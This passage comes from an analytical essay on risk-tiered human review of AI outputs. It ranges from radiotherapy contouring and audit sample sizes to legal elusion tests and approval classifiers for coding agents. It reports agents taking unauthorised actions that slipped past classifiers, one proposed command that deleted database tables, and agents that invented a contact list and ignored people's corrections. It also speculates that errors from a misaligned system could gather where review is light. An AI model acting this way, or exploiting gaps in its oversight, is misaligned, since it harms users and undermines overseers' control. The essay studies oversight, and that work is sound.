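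Grouping likely errors in one queue should improve detection there, because reviewers would encounter errors more often. The improvement depends on how well the department can sort the outputs. In the TOPGEAR example, flagging would raise the share of contours with an error only from 5% to about 11% in the queue. The change could be smaller still in breast screening, where Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's calculation that removing half of the cases would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Sorting also makes errors rarer in the cases left out of the queue.

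Applying this to contours is still an extrapolation. A contour reviewer isn't searching for a hidden object, and makes small edits so often that the work may not feel like a search for rare errors. But reviewers used to making harmless edits could still be unprepared for a dangerous error.

### The case for spending the hours elsewhere

These results support spending additional time on something other than reviewers, such as improving the software. In the bladder study, the average physician reduced a 10 mm error to about 7 mm, and the best of the 13 reduced it to about 4.3 mm. If the software's initial error had been only 6 mm, and the average physician had still left 70% of it, the remaining error would have been 4.2 mm, about the same as the best physician's. A hospital could use the better software for every patient, whereas its best physician can't review every case.

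Independent checks also avoid anchoring if they don't start from the contour under review. For example, the TOPGEAR tool independently predicts where the target should lie. But a second person who looks at the same contour may repeat the first person's mistake. Chen and Howe cite a search experiment in which, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

Another argument against relying on reviewers is political. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people cannot reliably protect the public from flawed algorithms, and that requiring oversight can make matters worse. An agency can use the promise of a human check to justify adopting an algorithm it should have rejected, then avoid accountability for the harm. Similarly, a radiotherapy department could buy worse contouring software because a doctor will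 check the results. If the doctor removes 30% of the error, most of the extra error will still reach the patient.

This is a good argument against treating review as proof of safety, but a weaker one for cutting review, because reviewers who leave 70% of an error still remove 30% of it. Åström and colleagues found that the AI consistently drew the bladder target too small and that manual editing was needed for adequate coverage. In the pancreatic cancer study, plans made from unedited outlines broke the organ dose limits far more often than plans made from manual outlines.

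Reviewers' corrections can also expose software faults, as they did with the shortened oesophagus contours at Imperial College. An automated check may find such a fault, but somebody still has to correct the contour for the patient being treated.

Better software makes errors rarer and therefore easier to miss, but it is still likely to greatly reduce the number that go uncaught. Suppose the share of outputs with an error falls from 50% to 1%, and the share of those errors that reviewers miss rises from 7% to 30%, as in the baggage experiment. The share of outputs with an uncaught error would fall from 3.5% to 0.3%.

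### Ways to improve the reviewer

Defenders of human review can reply that departments haven't yet tried hard enough to make it work. One proposal, usually called seeding, is to plant known errors among the real outputs so that reviewers encounter errors more often. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and notifies screeners at once when they find one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

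Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the real displays contained a T. For half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays, all containing a T, among 250 real ones, and showed the students the answer afterwards. These students found more of the real targets in this condition, with no significant increase in false alarms. The other students got the extra displays in one batch halfway through, half of them with a T, and also improved.

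In a later experiment in the same paper, students searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it. Eye tracking suggested that the students had learned to look for the planted letter's features, since they didn't inspect more items overall. So a department that planted only missing slices probably wouldn't make its reviewers better at noticing a smooth boundary in the wrong place.

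The benefit may also come from people reporting targets more often, whether or not they are there. Chen and Howe compared ordinary double reading with a system in which one person read each image but also saw many planted targets. The workload was the same, and the planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

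More false alarms may be acceptable for a high-stakes contour, because an unnecessary edit takes a minute or two, while a missed error could injure the patient. But more than 40% of the images in that experiment were planted, and a radiotherapy department could hardly devote so much of its reviewers' time to fake errors. It would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before treatment.

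A department could still use seeding on a smaller scale to measure its reviewers' detection rate, which the allocation model needs and edit rates can't provide. If reviewers found 42 of 60 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 58% and 80%. By planting similar errors in shorter and longer reviews, the department could also find out whether extra time helps reviewers catch more.

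Checklists take less effort. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends them against inattention, along with a consistent search strategy, short breaks and double reading. This recommendation is not experimental evidence that checklists catch more AI errors. The search experiments suggest that a checklist won't help much if it only slows reviewers down. A checklist with specific items, such as checking that the spinal cord outline reaches the last slice, might help more because reviewers would know what to look for, but it won't help with errors nobody thought to list.

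Another proposal is for the reviewer to draw a contour before seeing the software's. The prostate study supports this indirectly, since both oncologists' hand-drawn targets were closer to the experts' reference than their edited ones, but it didn't test drawing first and then looking at the AI's version. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined that order in mammography with trainee radiologists, who recorded their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Some still changed their assessment because they trusted the AI more than themselves, which was also the main reason they gave for changing only their confidence.

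Drawing first at least records what the reviewer thought, so a large disagreement with the software can prompt a second look. But it gives up much of the time that auto-contouring saves. At the speed Søbstad and colleagues measured, drawing takes nearly five minutes per organ, so a department would have time to do it only for a few high-stakes structures.

A reviewer could also save time by redrawing only the part of an outline that looks wrong. Since the physicians in the bladder study often noticed a bad contour but moved it too little, deleting that part and redrawing it might work better than adjusting the existing line. Neither contouring study tried this, but it would be simple to test.

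## What gets through when low-stakes outputs are checked lightly?

In risk-tiered review, the extra minutes for high-stakes outputs come from the low tier. In the worked example, the best split gave each of the 90 low-stakes outputs 1.1 minutes of review. With no ceiling on detection, that is enough to find about 42% of the errors in those outputs.

A short check can catch more errors than its length suggests, because a reviewer can start where an error is most likely. Lijo gave an AI reviewer one lookup to check a financial brief that took nine lookups to cover fully. The reviewer missed about two thirds of the planted errors, but caught the rest because it chose the faulty line twice as often as a random lookup would have. This test isn't evidence about how human reviewers would perform.

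### High-stakes outputs in the wrong tier

Suppose 1% of the low tier is actually high-stakes, an average of 0.9 outputs per batch, and each of these outputs carries 5 units of expected harm instead of 0.05. A reviewer who spends 1.1 minutes on a misplaced output leaves about 2.9 units of its expected harm in place, as much as would be missed in the whole batch if every output were in the right tier. The average missed harm per batch rises from 2.9 to 5.5 units.

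| Share of the low tier that is in truth high-stakes | Harm missed, equal time | Harm missed, best split | Harm missed, no review of the low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 21.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 15.9 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 36.4 | 28.9 | 49.1 |
| 20% | 52.8 | 54.9 | 93.6 |

Tiering beats equal time until about 18% of the low tier is mislabelled. At that point the low tier holds 16 high-stakes outputs, more than the 10 in the high tier. If reviewers could find at most half of the errors, the break-even point would be the same, because that limit halves both the gain from tiering and the extra loss from each misplaced output. Skipping review of the low tier entirely does worse than equal time once only about 5.5% of the tier is mislabelled.

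These figures assume that reviewers find errors at the same rate in both tiers, that the 10 outputs in the high tier belong there, and that nobody notices a misplaced output during its short review. The last assumption is pessimistic. If reviewers recognised half of the misplaced outputs and sent them for a full check, the extra loss would fall by about half.

How often tiers are wrong in practice depends on the rule used to assign them. For example, tiers based only on distance from the target would have put 21 of the 53 large dose differences in Marquez and colleagues' second dataset under light review.

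An audit should record what the misplaced outputs have in common, such as an implant or an unusual scan, because the rate of mislabelling alone is not much use. If a department knew only that 1% of its low tier was misplaced, it could shift a little time towards that tier and reduce the missed harm from 5.5 to 5.4 units. If it could identify the misplaced outputs and move them to a higher tier, the missed harm would fall to 3.0 units.

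### Small errors that add up

Low-stakes outputs can also do serious harm together, even when every one is correctly labelled. Suppose software produces 10,000 low-stakes outputs a year, and an error does 1 unit of harm in a low-stakes output and 500 in a high-stakes one. If 1% of the low-stakes outputs are wrong, the errors do 100 units of harm, a fifth as much as one high-stakes error. If an update then introduces a fault in 20% of the low-stakes outputs, the errors do 2,000 units, as much as four high-stakes errors.

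The two cases need different checks. Independent errors each have their own cause, such as one patient's anatomy, so correcting one doesn't fix the others. An audit of 300 outputs would catch about three of the 100 errors. The audit would measure the error rate, but only wider review or generally better software would reduce it.

The same audit would include about 60 outputs with the update's fault, and because these errors share a cause, one of them could be enough to identify it. Once the manufacturer or the department fixes the cause, it stops affecting unaudited outputs too. The shortened oesophagus outlines at Imperial College were an error of this kind. At their peak rate of five in 11 patients, a random audit of five patients' outlines would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one.

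An average error rate doesn't distinguish independent errors from a fault that affects every output. If each of 10,000 outputs a year has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the yearly total will nearly always be between 70 and 130 errors. A 1% chance each year of a fault that spoils all 10,000 outputs also averages 100 errors a year, but the total is zero in most years and 10,000 in a year when the fault occurs.

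Some shared faults are too small to notice in one output but show up when a department compares many. Mehrens and colleagues tested control charts for this purpose on an automated planning tool. The tool calculates each patient's dose, the clinic's own system calculates it again, and the chart tracks the difference. For the larynx, with one dose algorithm, the control limits were about 0.6 percentage points on either side of the average. A 1 mm change to one setting for the metal leaves that shape the beam moved the difference by about 2.5 points. A software upgrade could change such a setting by accident for every patient. The researchers intended clinics to use the charts to monitor the process and to keep checking each patient's plan as usual.

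A second AI system used as a checker may approve mistakes that both systems learned. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, compared several configurations from one model family and cautions that agreement between them is not independent evidence.

Errors can also grow as other work builds on them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in long-horizon planning, early errors compound over every later step. An output that looks minor by itself may therefore belong in a higher tier if many later decisions depend on it.

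### How many outputs to audit

When nobody reviews a tier, the department has no edit rate or error rate for it and can't work them out from careful review of the other tier. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves the equivalent result for filters that decide which items people will review.

Applied to errors, their argument is that the unreviewed outputs could all be correct or all be wrong, and the reviewed outputs would be identical either way. No analysis of the review records can therefore tell the two situations apart. Without further assumptions, the only safe upper limit on the number of unreviewed errors is the number of unreviewed outputs. A department needs to check whether errors are equally common in both tiers, so it can't simply assume that they are.

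The alternative is to audit a random sample of the tier. If a fault affects a share q of the outputs, the chance that n random audits include none of them is (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that has to be no more than 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

Auditors miss errors too. If they find a share d of them, q × d replaces q in the formula.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Audits needed, auditor finds every error | Audits needed, auditor finds half |
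|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that if an auditor's detection rate comes from planted errors, it applies only to the kinds of error planted. The sample has to be large enough for the kinds that are harder to find.

Choosing audits cleverly can't reduce these numbers very far. If 296 random audits of a tier's 10,000 unreviewed outputs find no errors, the department can rule out 100 or more errors in the tier with 95% confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof implies that any method with the same confidence and a 95% chance of passing an error-free tier needs at least 90 audits on average, even if it chooses each audit based on the previous one and also reviews the whole of the other tier.

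A lightly checked tier can contain errors even when a sample from it shows none. In one example, people audit 300 of 70,000 excluded items. If they find none that were wrongly excluded, the pool could still contain up to 853, at 97.5% confidence. Finding one in the sample raises that limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

The number of audits the department needs depends on what it wants to show. In the worked example, 16 clean audits are enough to show that less than 18% of the low tier is mislabelled, and therefore that tiering beats equal time. Showing that the share is below 1% takes 299 clean audits.

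Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of whether an organisation's staff still understand the research its AI systems produce. They calculate that 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail, assuming failures are independent. That many audits suits their main concern, a widespread loss of understanding. If only 1% of the work would fail, the same audits would have about a 16% chance of finding a failure.

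Small audit programmes are also slow. A department that audits 25 outputs a month needs a year to reach 299, and a software update in the meantime may make the earlier audits irrelevant. If updates arrive every six months, the department will audit about 150 outputs from each version, enough to rule out an error rate of 2% but not 1%.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have audited unreviewed material for years. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, but companies often hold too many to read, so search terms or software select some for review. The rest, together with the documents that reviewers reject, form the null set. As the court explained in a 2018 American case, *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant, and lawyers estimate it from a random sample.

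*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes one such test from a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Favro wrote the order as special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle arguments about documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,700 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502, and Favro estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained in it.

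O2COOL then asked for a targeted search of the null set, using product words and two people's names. The search returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of which had been in the sample. A broader search found another 18, plus related documents that brought the total to 50. Deal Genius refused to review them, and in July 2023 Favro ordered it to do so.

The 28 documents are weak evidence that the test was unreliable, although Favro thought they cast doubt on it. The sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if Deal Genius did everything correctly. The better criticism is that the test gave only limited information. Two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 are consistent with anything from about 70 to 2,000 in the full null set, and the elusion rate counts a routine email the same as one that could decide the case.

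The usual sample size gives a misleading impression of precision. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field became fixated on 2,399 documents because a sample of that size gives a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. That margin is of little use for judging a rate of 0.08%. Favro also gives 2% as an example of a rate below which the parties might agree to stop searching. In this case, a 2% rate would have left about 13,000 relevant documents behind.

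A low elusion rate can also hide a poor search, because it doesn't measure how many relevant documents the search found. Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents in the round before the test. Missing 530 documents would mean missing nine in ten relevant ones if only those 54 count as found, but about one in five if the 2,000 or more it produced late in the case are counted instead. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately samples can measure the share of relevant documents found.

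Even a reasonable sample may not satisfy a judge if nobody can check how it was done. HSF Kramer's *Manual disclosure review ordered due to concerns over party's computer assisted review* (2018) describes an English case in which a company left 220,000 documents unreviewed after estimating from a 1% sample that only 0.38% of them, about 840, were relevant. The judge found the process neither transparent nor independently verifiable, partly because the company had not explained how the sampling worked. Evidence from outside the sample also pointed to a problem, since 2,000 of the 3,000 documents the company disclosed late contained the agreed search terms and should have come up earlier. The judge ordered a manual review of 55,000 documents in three weeks.

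*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, says that courts have not settled what makes a search successful. It recommends defining the criteria before the review begins. A radiotherapy department could likewise decide in advance how many audits to do, what counts as an error, and what result would end light review.

### Moving outputs to a higher tier

A random sample covers the whole tier, but a department can also audit more heavily where it expects errors. Suppose a tenth of the tier comes from unusual scans, 5% of those outputs have errors, and the rest have none. A random sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including an error. If half of the 300 audits come from the unusual scans, the chance is over 99.9%. The department still needs some audits elsewhere in case its expectation is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues similarly combine risk signals with a random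 or stratified portion, which allows them to track trends.

Some events should move an output to closer review without waiting for an audit. In radiotherapy, these could include a metal implant, an outline much shorter than usual, or a provisional plan with a steep dose gradient at the edge of the organ. Other events, such as a new scanner or a serious error in the random sample, should move a whole class of outputs to closer review, at least temporarily. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who can scrutinise an assessment and what triggers action. Without such a record, an audit may find a fault that nobody has authority to act on.

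Auditing can also depend on how reliable each output appears. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops policies that audit as few AI decisions as possible while keeping unaudited errors below a target rate. The policies use a score, such as the AI's stated confidence, to choose which decisions to audit, and the guarantee is meant to hold even if errors change in response to earlier audits. All errors count equally toward the target, so a department would need a stricter target for outputs with higher stakes.

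Tiers also need periodic revision, because an organ's stakes change when a department adopts smaller safety margins or starts giving higher doses per session. After changing a tier in response to an audit, the department has to draw a fresh sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that it can't use the old sample to certify the new rule, because it used that sample to help design the rule.

Repeating the test until it passes is a related mistake. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this practice in legal review and warns that it favours samples that look good by luck. Suppose a tier with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing each test. If it is tested ten times, and the changes made between tests don't improve it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

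### Harm before the audit

The main objection to audits is that they find faults only after some people have relied on the faulty outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects an output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which aims to prevent future harm, often using data gathered over days or weeks. Auditing low-stakes outputs is mostly systemic oversight, so it does little for the people affected by the first faulty outputs.

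A department can estimate how many faulty outputs its software will produce before an audit reveals the fault. If it audits a random share s of outputs and auditors find a share d of the errors, each faulty output has an s × d chance of revealing the fault, so the average is 1/(s × d) faulty outputs. With 3% of outputs audited and half of the errors found, the average is 67, and there is a 5% chance of about 200 or more. The result doesn't depend on how common the fault is, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but affects outputs less often.

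It may be reasonable to accept sixty-seven slightly wrong outlines of a shoulder joint far from the beams to allow more time for checking the spinal cord, but it would not be reasonable to accept that many dangerous errors in the cord itself. Audits after use are acceptable when each error does little harm and people can reverse it, or when the harm builds slowly enough for someone to intervene. Legal document review often meets this test, since a party can hand over a missed document before the trial. If an error would be severe and permanent, the output needs review before use, even if past samples contained no errors.

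Radiotherapy falls between these cases. Nobody can take back a dose, but a standard course may last 30 sessions. If an audit finds an error after five, planners can correct the remaining 25 and perhaps compensate for some of the damage. Stereotactic treatment gives the whole dose in a few sessions, so an audit would have to take place before the first one.

Some audits can be done before any harm occurs. Manufacturers inspect a sample from a batch and hold the batch until the sample passes. A radiotherapy department can't make patients wait for 299 audits, but it can run a new version of its software on stored scans from past patients and audit the resulting outlines before using that version in treatment. This would catch many shared faults at no risk to patients, but not faults that appear later, when a scanner or protocol changes.

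## Does risk-tiered review carry over to general AI systems?

A radiotherapy department can sort its AI outputs in advance because it knows what they will be. Every contour outlines a named organ or target, and every contour goes into the same planning process. A general AI system may write code in the morning, run an experiment in the afternoon and answer a user's email in between. Tiering suits such a system only under four conditions, which held at least roughly in most of the earlier cases:

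- People can set the stakes of an output without relying on the system that produced it.
- A reviewer can tell whether the output is right.
- The harm from errors in the low tier stays small when those errors add up or combine.
- Errors don't gather where review is lightest.

### Setting the stakes independently

The stakes of a contour depend on factors the software doesn't control, such as the tumour's position and the prescribed dose. An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, and the stakes depend on what each action will do. The agent's own description of an action's effects is often the easiest one to obtain.

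Among AI agents, tiering is most developed in coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They used to ask the user to approve each potentially risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces most of these requests with three tiers.

| Action | Check before the action |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | None |
| Editing files inside the project folder | None, because programmers can inspect and undo the changes later |
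| Everything else, such as running commands or using the web | An AI classifier allows or blocks it |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that restricts the files and websites it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions inside the sandbox need no review, while a separate reviewer assesses requests to go beyond it, for example to visit a new website.

In both designs, a technical boundary determines the tier, so an agent can't lower an action's tier by describing it as harmless. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

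But a boundary is a crude guide to stakes, because it shows where an action takes place, not how much damage it would do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes giving the approver a short report of an action's actual effects, which a sandbox records. In one test, a user asked for a database update, but the command the agent proposed also deleted three tables. Claude Code's classifier had let it through. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

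The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. The median approval took about three seconds with or without the report. Using a sandbox is a promising way to measure stakes independently, although it can't show how a person will react to an email or what a competitor will do with leaked data.

Stakes also depend on what the user wanted. Deleting a folder is serious only if the user didn't want it deleted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

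Research results are even harder to place in a tier, because nobody may know yet which later decisions will rely on them. Identifying the kind of output also takes time. Naito compares a thermometer, whose reading is always a temperature, with a general-purpose AI system, whose reader must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation. Sorting outputs therefore takes some of the time that tiering is supposed to save.

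### Judging the output

High stakes justify more review only if the reviewer can find the errors. Code meets this condition better than most AI output, because programmers can run it and see some failures at once. Reid and colleagues call software engineering an exception for this reason. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and a long-range plan may have no correct answer to compare it with. An AI-run experiment falls in between, because a reviewer can run the code again but may not notice that the experiment tested the wrong thing.

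Moving an output like that to a higher tier wouldn't prevent much harm. Tiering therefore helps with the shortage of time in scalable oversight, but it doesn't by itself help people supervise systems that outperform them.

Reviewers may also become less able to judge AI output as they rely more on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

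### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defined a setting in which checking samples is enough. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If its behaviour gets worse when conditions change, developers can correct it before the losses become serious.

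Christiano's purpose was to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective for training, and not to design a review policy. The reasoning still applies to review, because both depend on correction arriving in time. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people intend, within

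C × ρ × k × √T

where C is a constant. If C and ρ are 1 and k is 10, the limit is 1,000 units of harm after 10,000 decisions and 10,000 units after a million. The total still grows, but the average per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Mathematicians can prove a limit of this form for some simpler learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano expects something similar but has only an informal argument.

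The limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one action could destroy a company's only copy of its data, ρ is about as large as the company's total possible loss, and good average performance doesn't protect the company. Sampling doesn't help much either, because an audit would probably miss such a rare action and would come after the damage anyway.

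High-stakes decisions therefore need a safeguard that works before the action, such as human approval or a rule that blocks it. Another option is to lower the stakes. With a tested backup, losing a database causes only a few hours' interruption, so reviewing a sample of actions may be enough. Christiano treats the rest of the alignment problem as "handling catastrophes", which is harder to define precisely.

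Harm can also build up through many minor decisions. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Retraining can't correct errors that nobody recognises, so the low-stakes argument holds only if people, or something they can trust, can tell good decisions from bad ones.

Reid and colleagues describe a mild case of errors combining. In mid-2025, four AI agents with shared files were organising an event, and one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Any sensible scheme would put creating an empty file in its lowest tier. Here the agents only wasted time, but a made-up result could spread through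 a series of AI-run experiments in the same way.

### Errors that gather where review is thin

Contouring software has no information about which organs reviewers will check only briefly. A more general system might be able to work out how people divide their attention. If it also had aims that its developers didn't intend, its errors could concentrate in the lightly reviewed tier. Random audits offer some protection because the system can't predict which outputs will be audited, but only if auditors can recognise the errors.

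Errors can also concentrate there without any such intent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's old jobs on a shared computing cluster. They then checked whether each action that changed something stayed within what the user had authorised.

| Tier | Actions | Unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions allowed |
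|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, exempt from checking | 93 | 51 | 51 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 160 | 91 | 64 |
| Total | 253 | 142 | 115 |

Auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised actions. More worrying for tiering, unauthorised actions made up 55% of the exempt tier and 57% of the checked tier, so the exempt tier was no safer. The agent used whichever tools were available, some of which happened to be exempt, and wasn't trying to avoid the classifier. The exemption relies on people being able to review and undo file edits, which is reasonable for ordinary code but less so for files that control live operations.

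Ji and colleagues designed the stress test's requests to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the 81% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. The test also used an early version of the system, which Anthropic has since changed. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, Anthropic's classifier missed about nine (17%), which is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 8% to 30%.

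People can create the same problem by reviewing some contributors' work less carefully. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) in open-source projects. About two thirds of those written with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. These figures don't measure errors, but people who know a project less well seem more likely to miss an AI's mistakes.

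### When software took over the approvals

Before auto mode, Claude Code's users approved almost all permission requests. Anthropic first reported a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Careful reviewers might approve just as many, since most requests are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Although some may simply have wanted a different approach, the contrast suggests that people think harder about a plan than about one more command in a long series.

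Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Auto mode assessed the same commands. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

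The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89.0%. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught six, so asking them to approve everything it cleared would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

This is strong evidence that routine clicking is a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence about careful human review. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the agent in the stress test mostly caused trouble with actions that looked ordinary.

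Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, an AI model did the grading, and the comparison leaves out harm in sessions that nobody flagged.

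Anthropic commissioned another test, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its newer models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation.

OpenAI made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a separate agent took over approvals at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions now stop for human approval about 200 times less often and that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests. These figures don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful, or what went wrong inside the sandbox, where most actions run without approval.

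Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They should do this better with fewer routine requests to review, since testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. But testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so removing the routine requests may not be enough.

### A company that doubled its output

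The best long-term evidence on lighter review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Across the company, pull request volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

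The published percentages imply roughly the following counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the change.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated review covered many of these changes, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

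The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The company reduced human review on a large scale without an obvious increase in failures, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to review routine code lightly.

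However, a revert records only an error somebody noticed, just as an edit rate records only the contour errors a reviewer corrected. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and developers may repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times by the study's estimate, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new AI-written ones. They also list incidents and harder-to-maintain code among the problems their measures miss.

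Although the share of changes reverted was stable, the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times by the same estimate. The study also didn't sort changes by risk, so it tested lighter review in general rather than tiering. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go without human review, then monitor the code that people no longer look at. They say that how best to divide human attention across AI output is still an open question.

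The decline in attention extends beyond one company. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, by mid-2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024. For changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. The drop could partly reflect longer or cleaner code, so it is a warning sign rather than a measure of missed errors.

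### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits of staff understanding, which they call comprehension audits, for companies that automate AI research. Independent auditors carry out each one as follows:

1. Auditors learn the company's systems and follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases.
2. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They may choose it for its importance, because it shows signs of little human attention, or at random.
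3. They study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team can't cram.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the team can appeal to a review board.

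Together, the team members must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and they must know the findings well. They don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows.

The grade controls whether development can continue. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fills the gap and the auditors verify the fix. The pause continues during an appeal. A conditional pass sets a deadline for improvement. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. No individual should face discipline, since people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

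These audits make good use of scarce experts, because one contribution can contain hundreds of code changes. They also directly test whether people can judge the work, which approval and revert rates cannot do. But a team can understand an experiment well and still be wrong about it. It is realistic not to require people to explain a model's behaviour, but that behaviour may pose the most serious danger. No company has tried these audits, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to stop its releases.

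Bodkin and colleagues could draw on little earlier research on scaling human oversight, and a lack of testing is common in this field. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that most proposed mechanisms had supporting arguments but no measurements. Many studies called for human oversight without specifying who should review, on what evidence, or with what power to overrule the system.

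### Keeping the workload within limits

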